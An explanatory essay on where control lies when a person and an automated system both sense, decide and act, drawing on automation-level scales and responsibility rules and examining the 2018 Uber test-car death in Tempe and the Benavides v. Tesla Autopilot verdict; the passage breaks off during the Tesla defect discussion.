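# Locus of control when a person and an AI system both run the full decision cycle

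## What control means when a person and a machine both sense, decide and act

A mixed human-agent system is one in which a person and an autonomous machine can each sense a situation, interpret it, decide what to do and act, all on the same task. Examples include a car that can drive itself while a driver sits at a working steering wheel, an airliner with an autopilot, and a software agent with access to a user's email. The locus of control in such a system is the source of the decision that takes effect. It can lie with the person for one function and with the machine for another, and it can shift from one moment to the next. In psychology, the phrase instead refers to a personality trait, the degree to which people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them.

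Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois that tried to bring artificial intelligence into the cockpit. The investigators worried at first about getting the technology to work, and then found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose courses of action that were each reasonable but conflicted. Such conflicts can arise without a fault on either side, because both can make decisions about the same aircraft.

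### The decision cycle

The decision cycle is the repeated sequence of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd called his version the observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop. Roboticists speak of sense-plan-act. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026), a study of decisions in manufacturing companies, uses trigger, decision and execution, with optional checks after the decision and after the execution. Whatever its name, the cycle has two features that matter for control. It repeats, so every action changes the situation that the next round of sensing picks up. Its stages can also be divided between a person and a machine, as when a machine does the sensing and a person does the rest.

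*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes one way to measure a machine's autonomy, by how little it depends on people in Boyd's loop. That dependence can differ for each stage of the loop and for each function of the machine. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate by themselves, but they do not choose their own targets. Calling the whole weapon autonomous or not autonomous would hide the most important fact about who controls it.

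A person and a machine can also run the same cycle on the same task. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) illustrates this with an industrial oven. A technician reads the thermometer, compares the reading with the temperature the job requires, and turns dials or opens vents to close the gap. An electronic controller reads a sensor, compares the value with a setpoint, and drives heaters or fans. Schrills and Franke offer their model as a vocabulary for designers, not as a tested theory. They also observe that the person and the machine feed different information into the cycle. In emergency care, an algorithm may predict from health records what resources a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient does not speak the language and will need more. This matters for control because the person and the machine can then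 reach different decisions, each sound given the information it was based on.

### Tools, divided tasks and two complete cycles

A tool acts on command, so the person makes all the decisions, however powerful or complicated the tool is. Power steering, for example, multiplies the force of the driver's arms, but the driver still chooses where to turn.

In a division of labour, a person and a machine can split the work by function, as when a driver steers and lets the car hold the speed. Inagaki calls this partitioning. They can also split it by stage of the decision cycle. The collision-avoidance system in airliners senses other aircraft, works out an escape manoeuvre and announces it ("climb, climb, climb"), but has no mechanical means of flying it. The pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard the advice when they are certain it is wrong. A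 division of labour can go badly, for instance if the car holds a speed at which the driver cannot steer round the next bend, but each function still has a single party whose decision counts.

When a person and a machine both run the full cycle on the same task, their decisions can conflict. For example, a technician might turn an oven down while its controller turns it up. A mixed human-agent system therefore needs a rule for which decision takes effect, which tools and divided tasks can do without. The rule might always give the person the final decision, or give it to the machine in emergencies that the designers have defined. If the designers write no rule, the outcome depends on which motor is stronger or on the order in which the software happens to process its inputs.

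One common solution is to let only one party be active at a time, which engineers call trading control, as opposed to sharing it. In Inagaki's example, the pilots of an airliner handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, may hand vertical navigation to the automation during the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Trading keeps the two parties from working against each other, but somebody or something must decide when control changes hands and to whom. Both parties must also have the same record of who has control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe a case in which the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software records the driver as in control, so neither runs the decision cycle even though both could.

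### Acting without an instruction

A machine in such a system can act without a person commanding that particular act at that moment. There is always some earlier instruction, because engineers wrote the software and, in the case of a car, an owner bought it and switched the function on. But the machine determines both that the act is necessary and when to carry it out.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, ask when a car should be allowed to do this. In one of their cases the vehicle ahead slows down sharply and the driver does not brake. The car could sound a warning, or it could apply the brakes. Suppose the danger is real and the driver is in fact doing nothing. A warning prevents the accident only if three things go right: the car recognises the danger, it recognises that the driver is not braking, and the driver reacts. Treating the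 car's two judgements as independent, Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the probabilities:

P(prevented by warning) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver reacts)

P(prevented by automatic braking) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, the warning prevents about 66 per cent of these accidents and automatic braking about 94 per cent. Braking can never do worse than the warning on this measure, whatever the values, because its calculation leaves out a factor that is at most 1. The model overestimates how many accidents both options prevent, because it counts an accident as prevented once somebody or something responds, even if the response comes too late.

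False alarms are an argument against letting the car act on its own. On a safe road, both designs are equally likely to intervene for no reason, but a needless warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, whereas needless emergency braking can get the car hit from behind. Waiting longer before judging the situation would reduce the errors, but it would also use up the seconds a driver needs to respond to a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a machine may sometimes have to take over on its own initiative if safety is a major aim. This contradicts a well-established principle of human-centred automation, that the human must keep final authority. Whether the machine should have this authority depends on how often it misreads the road compared with how often the driver responds too late, and on how much harm each mistake does.

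Their other case concerns a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. They distinguish two ways of stopping the driver. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while and the driver cannot override it. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but a driver who thinks the manoeuvre necessary can push through. The machine senses the same thing and reaches the same decision in both designs, but only soft protection lets the driver's decision take effect if the driver insists.

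A machine can act without an instruction and still carry out what the person is evidently trying to do. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia. Its pilots had responded at once to a warning of rising terrain, but they failed to retract the speed brake they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract it automatically could have avoided the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake at the same time.

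### Gates and switches

The oldest well-known scale for grading these arrangements came from underwater robotics. It grew out of Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and it ranks levels of automation. In the ten-level version that Inagaki reproduces, the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it proposes actions, first a complete set, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its proposal if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts by itself, and the levels differ only in whether it always informs the human, informs on request, or informs when it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later assigned a separate level to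 each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

The scale presents all of this as a gradual increase in the machine's share. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, and that the scale doesn't mark this change. They base the distinction on what causes the output. At level 5 the process produces nothing without the person's approval, while at level 6 it runs through to its result by itself, though the person can stop or alter it. Engineers and lawyers usually call these roles "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", although people use both phrases loosely.

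Levels 5 and 6 differ in the default action, meaning what the system does if nobody intervenes. If the person falls asleep, the proposal stays on the screen at level 5, while at level 6 the machine acts when the time runs out. Neither default is safer in general. Waiting for a sleeping driver's approval is harmless if the proposal is to overtake but dangerous if it is to brake.

A compulsory signature is a gate even if the official signs everything without reading it, because nothing would happen without the signature. Someone who watches a screen and could intervene but chooses not to holds a switch. That person has not caused the outcome, but would have resisted a bad one. If they use the switch, they become a cause of that particular result, just as a gatekeeper would be. Someone who reads the logs once a week can change only later decisions.

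Baum and Laux apply this to a single car. Suppose the car asks the driver to confirm before it changes lanes. If the driver does nothing, the car stays in its lane, so the driver is a gate and makes the decision that takes effect. A gate can only answer proposals, so the driver can refuse a lane change but cannot start one. The same car also chooses new routes around traffic jams. If the driver does nothing, the car follows the new route, but the driver can overrule it and usually has minutes to do so. For routing, the driver is a switch, and the locus of control lies with the car unless the driver objects.

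In emergency braking, the car brakes by itself, and the intervention time, from when a person could notice a problem to when it is too late to act, is shorter than a human reaction. The driver is therefore neither a gate nor a working switch, whatever pedals or buttons the car has, and the machine makes the decision. People can still influence that decision beforehand if they can adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance, perhaps within legal limits. Baum and Laux count this as an anticipatory form of involvement. The same driver can thus have three different relations to what the car does on a single trip, so there is no single answer to whether the driver controls the car.

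Baum and Laux do not consider a gate the stronger safeguard, even though nothing gets past it without a human act. A person who must click "approve" on every item, and does so without judgement, is part of the process and does not oversee it. They say oversight requires a person who is prepared for the task and in a position to monitor the system and intervene. They also see a conflict in having one person both take part in the process and oversee it. Having to act for the process to run keeps a person engaged, but it makes it harder to ask whether the process should be running at all.

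### Control as setting and reaching goals

Gates and switches show where single decisions are made, but people often care about whether they achieve a larger goal. A passenger who never touches the steering wheel can still arrive where they meant to go. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that control is the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. This definition excludes inevitable outcomes, such as the sun rising each morning. The paper also distinguishes the entity, which sets the goal, from the system, which achieves it. For example, a person sets the goal by choosing 20 degrees for an office, and a thermostat keeps the office at that temperature.

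They name four conditions for being in control. The entity must be able to set goals and change them later. It needs a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which is essentially the decision cycle. It needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter whatever gets in the way, including the ability to act fast enough, often enough and with enough force. Lastly, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole and not conflict with each other.

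In a mixed human-agent system, the conditions separate things that people tend to group together as "being in control". A passenger in a self-driving car can meet all four for the goal of reaching the airport, although the car does the sensing and deciding. A driver with both hands on the wheel and the full right to override the car can fail the third condition when danger develops faster than a human can move. The fourth fails if the car saves ten minutes by taking a motorway that the driver wanted to avoid.

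Who is in control also depends on whose goals are in question, and at what level. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company. The company sets goals for cost and punctuality and chooses the routes, while the truck driver sets goals for driving a given route on schedule. Each can be in control at their own level, and either can lose control while the other keeps it. A person can also lose control without the machine gaining it, as happens when the two keep undoing each other's corrections.

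In their definition of control, Chin and colleagues deliberately let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the circumstances and on the people who set the goals. Two experts who accept the definition could therefore still disagree about whether a particular driver was in control on a particular night. The definition is better for identifying which condition failed than for separating control from lack of control. It also allows an AI system to count as an entity that sets goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, even if it isn't conscious. In a mixed system, the machine may then be the source of some of the intermediate goals.

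### Authority, ability and responsibility

When a person works beside a machine, control involves authority, ability and responsibility. Authority is permission to make or override a decision. Ability is what a person or machine needs to use that permission: information, skill, tools and time. Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome, morally or in law. Military writers often define control more narrowly, as a kind of authority, the power of a commander over subordinate units.

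Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over from earlier research on human-machine systems a rule that connects them. They use it within an account of meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough control over autonomous systems to be morally answerable for them. Ability should be no smaller than authority, and authority no smaller than responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

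Permission to override is useless to someone who lacks the means to do it, and it is unfair to blame people for decisions they had no permission to make. The sign compares sets of tasks, not measured quantities. It means that nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task over which they have no authority.

A design can easily break the rule. If a car waits until the last second to alert the driver, the driver still has authority but can't use it. A driver with final authority over a fully autonomous car may have stopped following the traffic or lost driving skill through lack of practice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues see the same pattern in hiring, where a manager has the last word but merely signs off an algorithm's recommendations. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing number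 of jobs in which automation left operators with very high responsibility and very little to do.

Ability also changes from minute to minute, while authority and responsibility tend to stay as a manual or statute assigned them. An alert driver can become drowsy, and fog can blind the car's sensors. Read strictly, the rule supports Inagaki and Sheridan's case for automatic braking: if no human can react in time, the authority to brake should not rest with the human alone. By the same rule, responsibility for that decision should also shift away from the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to hold people responsible for an event that left them almost no time to react merely because they had been given full authority.

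Deciding who should bear the responsibility is harder. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reserve it for humans, so a machine can have ability and authority but can never be responsible. The responsibility must fall to someone else, whether an engineer, a manager, an operator or a user, and these people made their decisions months earlier or in another building. The rule can show that the person at the controls bears too much responsibility, but it does not determine how the others should divide the rest.

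### Five questions for any mixed system

The following questions show where control lies in a particular case. They apply to one function at a time, because the answers can differ between functions of the same car or trading system.

1. **Who senses what?** The person and the machine may have different information about the same scene, and a person who sees the road does not necessarily see what the machine has made of it.
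2. **Whose decision is the default action?** The test is what happens if the person does nothing at all, and what happens if the machine does nothing.
3. **Who can override it, and in what time?** An answer needs the formal permission, the physical means and the number of seconds or minutes available, compared with how long a person in that position takes to notice and respond.
4. **Who set the goal?** It may have been the user, an employer or the manufacturer, and the machine may have added intermediate goals that none of them chose.
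5. **Who answers afterwards?** The law, an employer's rules and ordinary moral judgement can each pick out a different person, and that person may have had no part in the decision that took effect.

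## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data and video of Vasquez. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore gives a timeline of what both the software and Vasquez did.

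The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras, a lidar unit (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. On routes that Uber had mapped in advance, the software did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. Vasquez could take over at once by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob. Uber's procedures required her to watch both the road and the software, to keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and to intervene in an emergency. The software did not need her approval to act, so if she did nothing, the car kept driving.

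### The last six seconds

The software had been driving continuously for 19 minutes when the car approached Herzberg at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
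| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle; predicted to travel along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; predicted to travel along the lane to the left | Looking down |
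| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering round it no longer possible; one-second pause begins | Looking down |
| 1 | Pause continues | Looks up at about this moment |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

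Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, so her successive positions pointed into the car's lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the software did not predict this. The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and from a goal that depended on the type of object. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It therefore treated Herzberg as stationary after each change. If the new label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, it predicted that she would move along the adjacent lane.

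The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's design did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had continuously tracked as a pedestrian. Uber had anticipated jaywalkers but relied on its operators to watch for them. It trained operators to do this with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

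### Action suppression

The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. In an emergency, it held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The delay was meant to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or to give the operator time to take over. No alert sounded when the delay began.

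After the pause, the software braked up to the two limits if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, so the alert came too late for anyone to act on it.

The braking limits mattered as well as the pause. Braking that builds up at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car had only 1.2 seconds. Even without the pause, these limits would have let the software slow the car by only about 8 mph before impact.

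Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because the unfinished software might detect hazards that did not exist and throw the car into extreme manoeuvres. Inagaki and Sheridan raise the same worry about false alarms in automatic braking, and it was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not link those collisions to false alarms, but they show the risk of stopping abruptly in traffic. The board accepted that a pause might be technically reasonable, but objected that Uber had combined it with a refusal to brake just to make an impact less severe, and had too little else in place to catch a mistake.

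### Volvo's disabled brakes

The car also had a second decision cycle, Volvo's factory-installed collision-avoidance system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake by itself. Uber had arranged for this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave the same two reasons. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake.

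Uber thus avoided a conflict between the two systems by turning Volvo's off when the car drove itself. As a result, Volvo's system protected people on the road when Vasquez drove, but not when she was only supervising, which is when her attention was most likely to wander.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

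Uber resolved the conflict between the systems before it resumed testing nine months after the crash. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority in which circumstances. It also removed action suppression and let braking build up faster, raising the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

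On the night of the crash, all of these choices depended on the operator. Uber assumed that an attentive person would recognise a hazard and take over in time. It also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so they had to judge, without a warning, whether the software was about to fail or would handle the situation as usual.

The two decision cycles broke down at different stages. The software sensed Herzberg early, misinterpreted her movement for more than four seconds, and then could not brake hard because of its own rules. Vasquez could have braked with the car's full force, about 0.92 g on that road, but she was not sensing anything ahead of her. Neither cycle made up for the other's failure, because almost no information passed between them. The car did not alert her that it was tracking an object it could not identify, and it did not respond to where she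 was looking.

### How much time she had

The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but even an attentive driver might not have noticed her then. The car was leaving a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from her, and she was then within the area a driver would normally scan. Stopping from 44 mph takes about 2.1 seconds. The board subtracted this from the time available and concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to brake.

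The subtraction is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining distance. At 0.92 g the car could have stopped in about 70 feet, the distance it actually covered in roughly its last 1.2 seconds. But the calculation assumes that the operator brakes with full force immediately.

Visibility was better than the widely seen video suggests. In it, Herzberg emerges from the dark about two seconds before impact, and Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that the streetlights lit the crossing adequately. A police officer driving the same car slowly towards the spot could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

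Earlier on the same trip, the software sounded an alert before disengaging, and Vasquez took the controls three seconds later. This was one routine handover, so it doesn't show how fast she could react. In the crash, she started steering about one second after she looked up and braked at about 1.7 seconds.

By that measure, an alert at the start of action suppression would still have come too late for her to brake before impact. A warning at 2.5 seconds, like the one in Volvo's simulation, might have given her a little time to slow the car. Two to four seconds is enough for someone already watching the road and expecting trouble, but it is very little for someone who first has to look up and work out what is happening.

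### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

Thirty-five years before the crash, Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Under the classic approach, the machine does the routine work and the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, which require more skill. The operator must understand the process, but people learn this by running it and seeing the results, and automation takes away that practice. The operator must also know the current state of the process, which takes time to absorb, and automation leaves little time for this.

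The operator must also notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, applies this to drivers expected to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

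Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. On the crash trip she looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the first loop, about 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing had gone wrong. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times.

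The board called this automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a machine less carefully than they should, typically because it seldom fails. The better the machine, the more likely they are to miss a failure, so improving the software can weaken the human safeguard against its remaining faults. Researchers have found the effect in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants, and the board had cited overreliance on automation in two earlier Tesla crashes.

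Uber had also made the job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording, and assigned both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. That operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or notice the operator using a phone.

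A camera in each car pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still found 18 operators breaking Uber's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The board found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber kept relying on its main safeguard even though occasional checks had shown that it was unreliable.

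### Probable cause and criminal charges

The board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also cited Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in that field. The board's other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. A civil jury might have had to assign each factor a percentage of fault, but the board did not, because its job is to prevent accidents rather than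 assign fault or legal liability.

Arizona had treated the presence of a person in the car as a sufficient safeguard. Less than three weeks before the crash, the governor ordered companies to submit a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside. Companies that kept an operator on board had to meet only the conditions that apply to ordinary cars, so Uber submitted nothing. The board also saw a gap between federal and state regulators. The federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but in a test car it may be unclear whether the computer is in control, the person is, or they share control.

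Prosecutors considered the criminal liability of Uber and its employee, Vasquez, separately. The local prosecutor's office passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest (WLRN, 2019). In March 2019 the county attorney there found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. The office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). It did ask for further investigation of Vasquez, which Lincoln Daily News reported was to include expert analysis of what she should have been able to see. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

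Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had failed to take precautions, above all by sending her out without a second employee, and that a crash was only a matter of time.

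The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at instead of the road. Authorities said she was streaming the television show *The Voice*. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. Soon after the crash she had given investigators a third account, that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no activity. The lawyers' version would make her conduct less frivolous and implicate her employer further.

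### Was she a moral crumple zone?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest operator may take the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The failure then appears to be the operator's fault rather than a flaw in the technology.

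One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News coverage blamed the operators for shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which the operators needed to know, and managers had put off repairs. Elish does not claim that operators are blamed after every accident. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the cases became public.

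Elish wrote about Tempe before the board published its final report. The media had quickly turned their attention to Vasquez after a video showed her looking down. The local police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault, but had not ruled out charges against her. Elish thought it fair to ask whether the job of safety driver was appropriate at all, given how badly people cope with sudden handovers.

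The criminal outcome fits this pattern because Vasquez was convicted, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, which had set the braking limits, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second operator. The investigation fits it less well. Most of the board's criticism concerned Uber, and the company later rebuilt much of its software and safety organisation, so the technology did not appear faultless.

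Control is the harder part of the test. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who acted on misleading information, Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and full permission to use them. The board concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She was trained and paid to watch the road, knew that phones were forbidden, and was putting at risk people who had not agreed to take part in a trial. The findings of the vigilance experiments are not a full excuse, since they concern people who try to keep watching and fail. The board described her longest look away as deliberate distraction, although it also called her distraction that night a typical effect of complacency.

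The experiments do show that Uber should have expected some of its operators to stop watching. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". Uber's failure to plan for such a lapse does not cancel the operator's fault.

Vasquez had enough control to be responsible for not watching the road. She had no say in whether the car would brake when she didn't. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, the people who designed and approved the system are responsible for that. Vasquez alone bore the criminal consequences of both her inattention and the car's failure to brake, and to that extent she was a moral crumple zone. Endangerment describes her part better than negligent homicide did, but prosecutors never brought Uber's part before a criminal court.

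## Dividing responsibility between a driver and Tesla's Autopilot

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found in August 2025 that the driver, George McGee, was 67 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33 per cent. No court assigned percentages of responsibility to Uber and its operator for the fatal crash in Tempe. McGee was an ordinary customer using Autopilot, which Tesla sold to the public, and nobody had trained or paid him to supervise the car.

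Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. This is Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale of driving automation, which means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when necessary. By default, Autopilot keeps driving unless the driver takes over.

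### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom set out the agreed facts before the trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

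The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. That is far longer than an attentive operator would have had in Tempe, so a lack of time does not explain the Key Largo crash.

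The car's software detected the stop sign, the stop line, the end of the drivable road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. It sounded no alert and did not apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no stated reason. The car was then about 150 feet from the Tahoe, roughly the distance it would have needed to stop with the brakes already fully on.

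### What the accelerator overrode

Tesla's defence depended heavily on McGee having pressed the accelerator. The evidence indicates that pressing the pedal affected some functions and left others running. If it had turned Autopilot off entirely, McGee would have been a speeding driver in an ordinary car.

| Function | Source of the decision before the crash | What the two sides disputed |
|---|---|---|
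| Speed | McGee, through the accelerator | Nothing of importance |
| Steering | Autosteer, with McGee's hands on the wheel | Whether his hands made him the one driving |
| Cruise-control braking | Nobody; a message had warned that the car would not brake | Whether the pedal had suspended the rest of the speed control too |
| Emergency braking | Nobody; neither McGee nor the car braked | Whether the pedal had disabled it, and whether it should have reacted to a car parked off the road |
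| Stopping at the sign | McGee; the car had no such function | Whether the car should at least have warned him |

Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays on when a driver presses the accelerator up to 20 per cent, and that McGee pressed it no further. The car kept steering. About 66 seconds before impact, it displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. This message appears once a driver has overridden the set speed for six seconds.

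According to the order, McGee received no other alert between that message and the crash, although the order also records an alert when Autopilot shut itself off. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. That period is nine seconds longer than the one in the order, which may explain part of the difference.

Emergency braking was the hardest function to assign. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs in the Card Sound Road case, had the car's data but could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the braking or it had failed independently. She could not establish which system had priority because the systems depended on each other in ways she called opaque. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber was known to have chosen to switch off Volvo's emergency braking.

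A driver who is pressing the accelerator may no longer want the speed he is commanding. McGee had asked for 62 mph on an open road, and he plainly did not want to approach a parked car at that speed. The speed brake that the pilots near Cali left extended was also an outdated command. However, a car that brakes while the accelerator is pressed could also stop a driver who is accelerating out of danger. Releasing the pedal would have let McGee's car slow to 45 mph, with about half the energy in any collision, but the car still would not have stopped at the sign.

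### Tesla's case: the driver alone was in control

Tesla argued that McGee had made the car go and that any other car would have responded the same way. He knew the road and had stopped at that sign dozens of times, always by braking. He testified that driving safely was his responsibility even with Autopilot on. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and one of them accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds.

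Tesla also denied that the car was defective. Under Florida law, plaintiffs can prove a design defect in two ways. Under the consumer-expectation test, they must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, they must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The jury must judge the design by what engineers knew in 2019, when Tesla built the car.

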